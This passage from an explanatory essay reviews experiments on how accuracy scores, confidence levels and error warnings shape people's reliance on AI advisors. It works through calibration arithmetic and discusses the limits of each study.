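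People were sensible to compare the model with themselves, since the alternative to the model's answer was their own. A display that gives only the advisor's score leaves out the user's own. Yin and colleagues suggest asking people to make some predictions alone before they use a model, so that they learn how good they are at the task.

The second and third experiments varied the score. In the second, with 757 people, the model got either 55% or 100% of the first twenty predictions right. People who had seen the perfect score still relied on the model more when its stated accuracy was 90% rather than 60%, but stated accuracy had no significant effect on those who had seen 55%. In the third, 1,042 people saw a score of 55%, 80% or 100% and then got identical advice on the next twenty cases. Those who had seen higher scores switched to the model's answer more often, whether its stated accuracy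 was 50% or 90%.

*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) used the same task to test several indicators together. Its 1,224 participants were told that the model's accuracy was 60% or 90%, and halfway through they saw that it had scored 55% or 95% on the first twenty cases. Each prediction also came with a confidence level, which did not reliably affect whether people followed the prediction. On the last twenty cases, the model gave everyone the same predictions, 80% of which were right.

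The table shows how much each indicator changed people's responses in the second half. The unit is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread between people.

| Response | Stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% | Score of 95% instead of 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to the model's answer | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Agreeing with the model | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Belief that its predictions were right | 0.27 | 0.45 |
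| Overall trust rating | 0.10 | 0.77 |

If switch rates followed a bell curve, a value of 0.75 would mean that the average person who saw the high score switched more often than about 77% of those who saw the low one. For stated accuracy, the equivalent figure would be 58%. Among people whose model was performing poorly, the 30-point difference in stated accuracy raised switching by only about 5.5 points before anyone saw a score.

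Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that relying so heavily on twenty cases may be irrational. We can use the counting rule to see when it is. Suppose a user reads that a model got 450 of 500 test cases right, then sees it get 11 of 20 right. If the test cases were just like hers, she should add the two records and estimate the model's accuracy at 461/520, or 89%. If she had seen it get 19 of 20 right, her estimate would be 90%, so the score on her twenty cases should make almost no difference to her estimate.

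A model that is 90% accurate would get 11 or fewer out of 20 right only about once in 17,000 sets of 20 answers. A sensible user who saw that score would suspect that the test cases were not like hers and give them much less weight. If she counted the 500 test cases as only ten answers, she would estimate the model's accuracy at 67% after 11 out of 20 and 93% after 19 out of 20. A strong reaction to the score is reasonable when the score is very unlikely given the stated accuracy. It is harder to defend when the two are compatible, as with a score of 16 out of 20, because a model that is 90% accurate scores that low or lower about 13% of the time.

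In this experiment, the low score still led people to reject useful advice. On the last twenty cases, the model was right 80% of the time, and participants on their own were right 63%. Participants could hardly have foreseen this, because the researchers had chosen the cases to make the model's accuracy change.

These results show that people pay attention to a score, which counts against the idea that they ignore an advisor's overall record. They don't show that a score can outweigh a striking success, because no single success could stand out when the model gave only yes-or-no answers and participants didn't know which were right.

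### Knowing which is better and still not using it

A score can correct users' beliefs without changing what they do. In the soldier-spotting experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, most students bet on their own answers even after learning that the automated detector had made far fewer errors. The same report cites another study in which 67% of students ignored an aid's decisions after learning that, over 200 trials, it had made half as many errors as they had.

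*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, 2002) separates three kinds of mistake. An operator makes a recognition error if she doesn't realise that she can choose between using the machine and doing the task herself. She makes an appraisal error if she misjudges how well she or the machine would do. She makes an action error if she knowingly chooses the option with the worse expected result.

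Suppose a student has made 40 errors in 200 trials and the aid has made 20. She will earn 50 cents for each correct answer in ten more trials, so she can expect $4.00 if she relies on herself and $4.50 if she relies on the aid. If she chooses herself because she thinks she made only 15 errors, she is making an appraisal error, and showing her the totals could correct it. If she already knows the aid makes half as many errors and still chooses herself, she learns nothing new from the totals. She may dislike being paid for a machine's work, or think that being responsible for her own result is worth the 50 cents she expects to give up.

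Seeing the totals doesn't guarantee an accurate appraisal. The student might believe she was improving and would beat the aid over the next ten trials. To find out, an experimenter would have to ask her to predict both scores just before she chose. In Dietvorst and colleagues' research, most participants who had watched the model perform bet against it, even though on average they gave it the better chance of success. That looks more like an action error.

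A user who knowingly rejects a better advisor may respond to something other than information. Yin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more willing to rely on an algorithm's forecasts when they could adjust them slightly. The option to adjust forecasts gives users more control but no new information about accuracy.

Outside the laboratory, it is often unclear whether people are making a mistake and, if so, which kind. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, describes an analysis of 136 studies that compared algorithms with clinicians on health predictions. The algorithms did better in 64 studies, about equally well in 64 and worse in 8, yet their use in medicine remained limited. Some clinicians may not have known these results, and others may have had practical or legal reasons not to use an algorithm.

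Accuracy figures sometimes change how people use automation. People tend to ignore alarms that have often been false, and Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1995 study in which publicising an alarm's trustworthiness reduced this tendency. But the students who saw the soldier detector's verdict first relied on it too much whether its stated reliability was 60%, 75% or 90%. They received the figure only near the start, and the researchers suggest that feedback after every trial might have worked better.

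### Revealing that an advisor is poor

A stated accuracy figure should matter most when the advisor is much better or worse than users expect. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* with transcripts of a 1950s American game show. In each episode, three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. The 545 participants read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guess for each transcript and could keep their own or switch to the AI's.

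The AI's guesses came from GPT-4. The researchers chose transcripts on which it had been right once, twice or three times out of five, so the advisors were 20%, 40% or 60% accurate. Half the participants learned their advisor's accuracy before deciding. The switch rate in the table is the share of all transcripts on which people took the AI's guess after making a different one themselves. The accuracy of people's first guesses is their final accuracy minus the reported change.

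| AI's accuracy | Switches, figure hidden | Switches, figure shown | Accuracy before → after advice, figure hidden | Accuracy before → after advice, figure shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 31% → 26% | 25% → 25% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 40% → 38% | 42% → 44% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 38% → 48% | 36% → 46% |

When people didn't know the advisors' accuracy, they switched to all three advisors' answers about equally often. The worst advisor made them less accurate than they were alone, while the best raised their accuracy by ten points. Knowing the accuracy figure made people rely less on the two poorer advisors and hardly changed how much they relied on the best. The gap in switching between the best and worst advisors grew from 3 points to 9.

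Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that revealing the poor advisor's accuracy prevented the loss of accuracy among users. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the two groups finished with almost the same accuracy, at 26% and 25%. Only the group that didn't know the figure became less accurate, but it had started about six percentage points higher, apparently by chance. The clearest sign that the figure helped is that people who knew it switched less. With the advisor that was 40% accurate, those who knew the figure finished significantly more accurate, at 44% compared with 38%.

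The figure mattered for some advisors and not others because of what participants already expected. Those who had not seen a figure thought on average that the AI had got three out of five right, whichever advisor they had, so an accuracy figure of 60% matched what participants already believed. Users who expected the AI to be nearly perfect might have relied on it much less after seeing the same figure.

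The figure was also unusually informative because it described the same five transcripts that people were judging. If the AI had got one of the five right, then without any other clue, each of the two contestants it had not picked was twice as likely to be telling the truth as the one it had picked. Even so, people took this AI's guess over their own on 14% of transcripts. An ordinary accuracy figure comes from other questions, so it would probably have less effect.

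Companies often describe an AI without giving an accuracy figure, and the description alone can change how people use it. In *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025) gave students practice job interviews, then gave them scores for how concise and how anxious their answers were. The 42 students in the analysis believed an AI had produced the scores, but the researchers had worked them out by hand. Half the students read that a graduate student had built a basic model from 150 interview transcripts, and the others read that Meta had built an advanced one trained on 63 million news articles.

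Students who read about the advanced model rated their own answers closer to its scores and were more willing to apply its advice in future interviews. Their trust ratings were not significantly higher, but the study had so few students that it could have missed a difference. With the rain forecasts, too, behaviour changed without a clear change in ratings.

Users can reasonably expect more from a model described as having better data and more expert developers when they know nothing else about it. The description would be biasing users if it still affected them after they had seen a reliable score. Chu and colleagues did not test this, because their students never learned how accurate the feedback was. An experimenter could show the same score beside each description and see whether the descriptions still made a difference.

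### Answers marked one by one

An overall score doesn't show which questions an advisor got wrong. A chatbot that answered 15 of 20 questions correctly may have missed one question in each of five subjects, or all five questions about tax. The user needs to know which before she asks about tax again. A history with each answer marked right or wrong would show her, if she is willing to read it.

An overall accuracy figure or a running score could also reduce order effects, because the user would see weeks of answers at once. In Herold and colleagues' study, the position of a winning streak hardly mattered to people who read finished lists.

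A list may do less to limit the influence of striking answers. The boiler diagnosis would still stand out among nineteen dull entries, and rereading it might even refresh the user's memory of it. A total above the list would remind her that the diagnosis counts only once, much as the summary in Anthis and colleagues' study may have drawn bidders' attention away from which diagrams had gone wrong.

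An experiment could test whether totals and lists have different effects. All users would get twenty answers from a chatbot, fifteen of them right. The answers would be the same for everyone, except that one correct answer would be brilliant for half the users and routine for the rest. A week later, some users would see the total number right, some a list of the answers marked right or wrong, some both and some neither, and all would decide whether to accept new answers. If a display counteracts salience, the brilliant answer should increase acceptance less among users who see that display than among those who see neither.

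### How an honest score can mislead

A score based on few answers can be far from the advisor's true accuracy. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate which accuracies are compatible with a score:

range = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

An advisor that gets 17 of 20 answers right scores 85%, but the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 64% to 95%. A score of 850 out of 1,000 is also 85%, but its interval runs only from about 83% to 87%. Fifty times as many answers make the interval about seven times narrower.

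A running score is an exact number, but it partly reflects luck. Yin and colleagues warn that people may distrust an accurate model because it did badly on the first few cases they saw, and they urge designers to show how uncertain such scores are. A display could say "17 of 20 right, so probably between 64% and 95% accurate", or give no percentage until there are more answers.

The range around the score accounts only for chance. The score can also be wrong because of who marked the answers. If users mark the answers themselves, any wrong answer they fail to notice is counted as correct, and the displayed score makes the resulting figure look like a measurement of the advisor's accuracy.

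Other markers make mistakes too. Suppose a company uses a second AI that marks both right and wrong answers correctly 90% of the time. A chatbot that is 90% accurate would score 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, and one that is 60% accurate would score 58%. The 30-point difference would shrink to 24. The same formula applies when users judge an advisor by whether it agrees with them, with the user as the marker. If the second AI tends to make the same mistakes as the chatbot, it will mark some wrong answers as right, and the score may be too high rather than too low.

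Many chatbots let users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but most people don't rate every answer. This distorts a score based on the ratings, much as selective memory distorts a user's impression of the chatbot. Suppose a chatbot gives 200 answers and gets 150 right. If users approve 20% of the right answers, reject 10% of the wrong ones and ignore the rest, there will be 30 approvals and 5 rejections. The score would be 86%, although the true accuracy is 75%.

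A company also has to decide which questions to count. If a chatbot declines to answer 30 of 100 questions and gets 63 of the other 70 right, it was right 90% of the time when it answered, but it gave a right answer to only 63% of the questions. A company could honestly report either figure. A user deciding whether to believe an answer needs the 90% figure, while one deciding whether the chatbot is worth paying for may care more about the 63% figure.

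An overall accuracy figure also depends on the mix of questions tested. Suppose a chatbot gets 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right. On a test in which 80% of the questions are easy, it will score 88%. A user who looks up the easy things herself might ask it 80% hard questions, and it would get only 67% of hers right. Her own running score would reveal the difference, but unlike the stated figure, it would not be reliable from the first day. She would have to ask enough questions first, and someone would have to be able to mark the answers.

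When the company replaces the model, the answers already counted in a user's running score came from a model she no longer has. Suppose the old model got 17 out of 20 right and the new one has got 3 out of 5 right. The combined score is 80%, but it mostly reflects the old model. Restarting the score gives 60%, with an uncertainty range of about 23% to 88%, which is too wide to be of much use. The company could instead run the new model on the same thousand test questions as the old one before releasing it, and show the date and model beside each score. The user would then know whether the new model does better on the test, but not yet whether it does better on her own questions.

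## Showing how accuracy varies by question and by answer

A user can know an advisor's overall accuracy and still make poor decisions about particular answers. Suppose an advisor is right 95% of the time on four fifths of a user's questions and 45% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 45%, or 85%. If the user gives every answer an 85% chance of being right, her trust is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, because it is the same for both groups of questions. She accepts every answer, even on the questions where the advisor is wrong more often than right, and is right 85% of the time.

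Now suppose she finds out which questions make up the weak fifth, and that she can get 65% of them right on her own. If she answers that fifth herself and leaves the rest to the advisor, she will be right 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 65% = 89% of the time. The four-point gain is the weak share of the questions (0.2) times the 20-point gap between her accuracy and the advisor's on them. If she too got only 45% of them right, she would gain nothing by answering them herself, though she would know to ask someone else.

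An interface could show the advisor's accuracy for each type of question, or a confidence level with each answer. With accuracy broken down by type, a correct boiler diagnosis would count toward the figure for household repairs but not the one for medicines. Confidence levels could also help a user tell good answers from bad ones on the same subject.

### Telling users where an AI fails

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave 225 people one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or naming birds. In each task, some people worked alone, some saw a simulated AI's answers, and some also saw warnings about the kinds of items it handled badly. Each person judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, 2 of 5 from one group it handled badly and 1 of 5 from another. In the review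 task, these two groups were reviews of under 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks.

People who saw the warnings were better at spotting fake reviews and naming birds than people working alone. They did no better on satellite images, which people working alone already got about 90% right. The warnings did not significantly raise overall accuracy on any task compared with showing the AI's answers alone. They helped most clearly with two similar woodpeckers. The AI's answers made people worse at telling the two apart, and the warnings removed that loss. Trust ratings did not change significantly.

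The warnings about reviews could have helped people much more than they did. Because a review is either genuine or fake, anyone who reversed the AI's answer on both weak groups and followed it on everything else would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%. Participants averaged less than 73%, the score they would have got by always following the AI. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people who knew the AI was probably wrong were still unsure whether to override it.

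In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) began by teaching people rules about when to use an AI. One task was to decide whether a blurred road photograph contained a traffic light. People working alone got 78.5% right, and the AI alone got 79.0%. People using the AI got 77.2% without the teaching and 82.6% with it. On multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5, teaching made no difference (74.4% compared with 75.0%).

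The size of the accuracy gap between people and AI may explain the different results. On traffic lights, the two were about equally accurate overall, so people were probably better on some images. On the multiple-choice questions, people alone got 53% right and the AI got 73%, so many people had no better answer even where the AI was weak. Mozannar and colleagues suggest a similar reason, and add that GPT-3.5's explanations sometimes expressed uncertainty, which already warned people.

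Everyone who used the AI in these experiments, taught or not, also saw a card listing its accuracy for different categories. Some categories were hard to use. For example, the card listed 62% accuracy for images with one to four traffic lights and 86% for images with none, but users had to finish the task to know which figure applied.

### How concentrated are the errors?

A user who correctly predicts that an AI will fail may still have no better answer. For this reason, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, measured whether people could anticipate the AI's errors instead of how many questions they got right. They asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, taught them the patterns that Mozannar and colleagues had found, and asked about the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 improved.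 The study had no comparison group that repeated the questions without being taught, so practice could explain some of the gain.

The teaching also made people worse at anticipating errors on some subjects. Their success rate rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. They seem to have matched some questions to descriptions that didn't fit them. A user with an accurate breakdown by subject could make the same mistake, since a question about the right dose for a 12-kilogram child involves both medicine and arithmetic.

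Stringham and colleagues use two measures to decide which weaknesses are worth teaching. Coverage is the share of all the AI's errors that fall in a category. The error ratio is the category's wrong answers divided by its right ones. For the advisor that is 85% accurate overall, the weak fifth of questions contains 11 of every 15 errors, a coverage of 73%, and has 55 wrong answers for every 45 right ones, an error ratio of 1.2. A user who didn't rely on the advisor for those questions would avoid nearly three quarters of its errors.

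Real errors can be much more scattered. The researchers looked at 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted into 49 skills, and set aside one skill on which accuracy was zero. GPT-3.5 got at least a third of the problems wrong on each of five skills, which together accounted for 38% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o did that badly on only one skill, which accounted for 11% of its errors, so a user who avoided it for that skill would still meet the other 89%. If later models follow this pattern, short lists of weaknesses will become less useful as models improve.

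Narrower categories might reveal more concentrated weaknesses, but each would contain fewer answers, making its measured accuracy less reliable. If a user has asked four questions on a subject where the advisor is 45% accurate, there is a 24% chance that at least three of the answers were right. A company could avoid this problem by pooling thousands of users' questions, if someone could mark the answers.

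Users may also pay less attention to longer lists. Cabrera and colleagues cite research in which people stopped paying attention to constant alerts, and recommend describing only weaknesses that are common or have serious consequences.

### Five amounts of information

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) directly compared a breakdown of accuracy with a confidence level. After ten practice cases, 272 people predicted whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. After each prediction, they learned whether they were right. The AI was right 80% of the time.

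| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without an AI. Showing the AI's overall accuracy along with its prediction helped almost no more than showing the prediction alone. Even the best group beat the AI by only 2.5 percentage points, or one more correct prediction in 40.

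The researchers chose cases so that the AI's confidence and its accuracy for similar people were either both above 80% or both below 80%. Four of the AI's eight errors came with low figures, which were useful warnings, and the other four came with high figures, which were misleading. The table shows how each display changed the odds that people would follow the AI, compared with people who saw only its predictions.

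| Case | Odds with confidence shown | Odds with accuracy for similar people shown |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 2.1 times as high | 2.2 times as high |
| AI wrong, low figure | 0.6 times as high | 0.6 times as high |
| AI wrong, high figure | 2.8 times as high | 1.9 times as high |

People paid attention to the figures, which helped or harmed them depending on whether the figures were good warnings. Across all eight errors, neither display significantly reduced how often people followed the AI. People's scores improved mainly because they accepted more of its right answers. Behzad and colleagues conclude that showing accuracy for similar people produced slightly better-calibrated trust than showing confidence, but the two groups did not differ significantly when the AI was wrong.

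### Learning what an AI's confidence means

A confidence level of 90% is well calibrated if 90% of the answers given that level are right. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that language models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models also assign more confidence to their own answers than to answers in the user's message. The researchers therefore recommend putting the answer in the user's message before asking the model how likely it is to be right.

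Confidence that is always too high can still be useful if people learn to discount it. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether they do in an experiment with 200 people and 50 trials. In each trial, participants watched coloured dots move for one second. They then saw which colour an AI had picked as the most numerous and how confident it was, judged whether it was right, and immediately found out. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only clue.

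The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence meant something different in each:

| AI's confidence | Best rule for judging it right | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Confidence above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | Confidence above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | Confidence above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Confidence below 50% | 42% | 69% |

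People learned to correct for the AI's overconfidence or underconfidence about as well as they learned to use its standard confidence. The group with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end.

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with two numbers, *b* and *w*:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a 50% chance has log-odds of 0. Baseline trust, *b*, raises or lowers a user's trust in every answer. Sensitivity to confidence, *w*, determines how much more the user trusts a confident answer than a hesitant one, so it affects the user's resolution. On average, participants started with a *b* of about 0.60 and a *w* of about 0.69, which means taking a stated 50% as a 65% chance of being right and a stated 90% as 89%. By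 the end, people whose AI was overconfident had a *b* of about −1.9 and a *w* of about 2.8. They would take 50% as a 13% chance and 90% as 99%, which was much closer to the truth for that AI.

In the model, both numbers change after each answer in proportion to how wrong the user's expectation was. Suppose a new user thinks an answer has an 89% chance of being right, and it turns out to be wrong, an error of 0.89. People with the overconfident AI changed *b* by 0.46 times the error after a wrong answer, so hers would fall by 0.41, to 0.19, and she would now take a stated 50% as a 55% chance instead of 65%. After a right answer, they changed *b* by only 0.29 times the error. With an underconfident AI, right answers changed *b* more than wrong ones did. People therefore reacted most to whichever outcome showed how the AI's confidence was misleading, which counts against the idea that failures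 always outweigh successes.

Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants failed to get more than 60% of the last 20 trials right, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. Those who failed had mostly stopped using the confidence level (their average *w* was 0.01) but had not learned to reverse it.

These conditions were unusually good for learning. Someone who followed the best rule would have judged 97% of the answers correctly, and participants got feedback within moments. Rechkemmer and Yin's participants, who mostly ignored confidence levels, never learned which individual predictions were right. A user who never finds out whether a chatbot's answers about medicines were right can't learn what its confidence means on that subject. A user who does learn to discount an overconfident chatbot will trust a well-calibrated replacement too little.

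### The damage from confident mistakes

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, tested how people react when an AI's confidence suddenly misleads them. Participants saw 60 answers to questions with invented premises, so they could not look the answers up. They used the AI's confidence to judge whether each answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgement, and then learned whether they had judged correctly. In the comparison group, confidence was a good guide throughout, at 45% to 85% for right answers and 20% to 55% for wrong ones. Another group saw ten answers with confidence in these ranges, then five wrong answers with confidence of 70% to 100%, then 45 more answers with confidence in the original ranges.

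People who saw the five confident errors bet an average of 5 cents and judged correctly 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the comparison group. Seeing five right answers given with low confidence lowered bets less.

The researchers then varied the number of confident errors. One error had no significant effect on bets. Five lowered them by 1.4 cents, and seven or nine lowered them no more than five did. By the last 20 questions, people who had seen five errors had learned to read the AI's confidence again, and judged its answers almost as well as people who had seen none (90% correct compared with 92%). But they were still cautious about betting on it, and bet 5.3 cents compared with 6.8.

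Some of that caution was reasonable. Before the errors, a typical participant would have seen about three answers with at least 70% confidence, all of them right. After the errors, the count at that level would have been three right and five wrong, and by the end of the session about 14 right and five wrong, or 74% right. Someone in the comparison group would have seen no errors at that level. The sessions averaged less than seven minutes, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would last until the next day.

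Confident errors in one subject reduced users' trust more in that subject than in the other. When only the mathematics questions or only the trivia questions included confident errors, bets fell by 0.9 cents on the affected type and 0.5 cents on the other. This suggests that showing accuracy by subject could protect trust in the unaffected type, although Dhuliawala and colleagues did not test this.

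Chatbots usually express confidence in words instead of percentages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites research in which English-language models were less accurate when they expressed certainty. Users of such models would face something like the reversed condition in Li and Steyvers's experiment, which many people never mastered even with immediate feedback.

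### Interfaces that respond to trust

An interface could also change what it shows based on how much the user trusts the AI. *Adjust for Trust* tested this with members of the public answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from a list of symptoms. After each of 30 cases, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust in a simulated AI from 0 to 10. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% at other times. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times.

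The adaptive interface gave reasons why the AI's answer might be right when a participant's trust was below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. The researchers measured inappropriate reliance, which is the percentage of wrong answers accepted plus the percentage of right answers rejected. Reasons in favour reduced inappropriate reliance by 9% to 38% at low trust, depending on the task, and reasons against reduced it by 19% to 36% at high trust. Giving reasons every time helped less and sometimes made decisions worse.

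The researchers repeated the science task with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 people in each group. These results cover cases in which the participant first disagreed with the AI:

| Trust before the answer | Measure | Ordinary interface | Adaptive interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Right answers rejected | 65% | 44% |
| High | Wrong answers accepted | 56% | 42% |
| Low or high | Final answers right | 58% | 68% |

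These comparisons are imperfect because the interface can affect later trust. The people who reach a rating of 9 with one version may therefore differ from those who reach it with the other. Also, few people would rate their trust after every answer in ordinary use. Trust can instead be estimated from earlier results, but the best estimate in the study had a correlation of only 0.51 with what people reported.

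A trust rating above 8 is also not always too high. The simulated AIs were right 64% or 71% of the time. If an advisor were right 97% of the time, reasons against its answers would nearly always be reasons to reject a correct answer. *Adjust for Trust* suggests that future interfaces compare the user's trust with the AI's accuracy instead of using a fixed threshold.

Some displays influence decisions by showing something untrue. One display in *Adjust for Trust* showed people with low trust the message "AI is thinking" for ten seconds, although the AI did no extra reasoning, and this didn't help. Making people with high trust wait ten seconds before deciding did reduce overreliance, without showing them anything untrue.

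Nizri and colleagues changed the probabilities that people see. If people treat a stated 90% as 80%, their method displays 90% when the real chance is 80%. In a loan-approval task with 175 people, as in their rain experiment, the changed numbers brought decisions closer to the forecasts. Correcting the model's own miscalibration had no clear effect, perhaps because its probabilities were off by only six to nine points on average. But anyone who takes the displayed 90% literally will be misled. The researchers also measured only how closely people followed the forecasts, not whether they approved better loans.

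A company that profits from heavy use could give sceptical users reasons to accept the advisor's answers and never give trusting users reasons to reject them. This could even make users more accurate. Suppose a user disagrees with an advisor on 100 two-option questions, and the advisor is right on 70 of them. If she accepts half of its answers, whether right or wrong, she accepts 35 right answers and rejects 15 wrong ones, so she ends up right on 50 questions. If the interface persuades her to accept 90% of them, she ends up right on 63 + 3, or 66. An auditor who checked only her final accuracy would miss that she now accepts 27 wrong answers instead of 15 and is no better at telling them from right ones.
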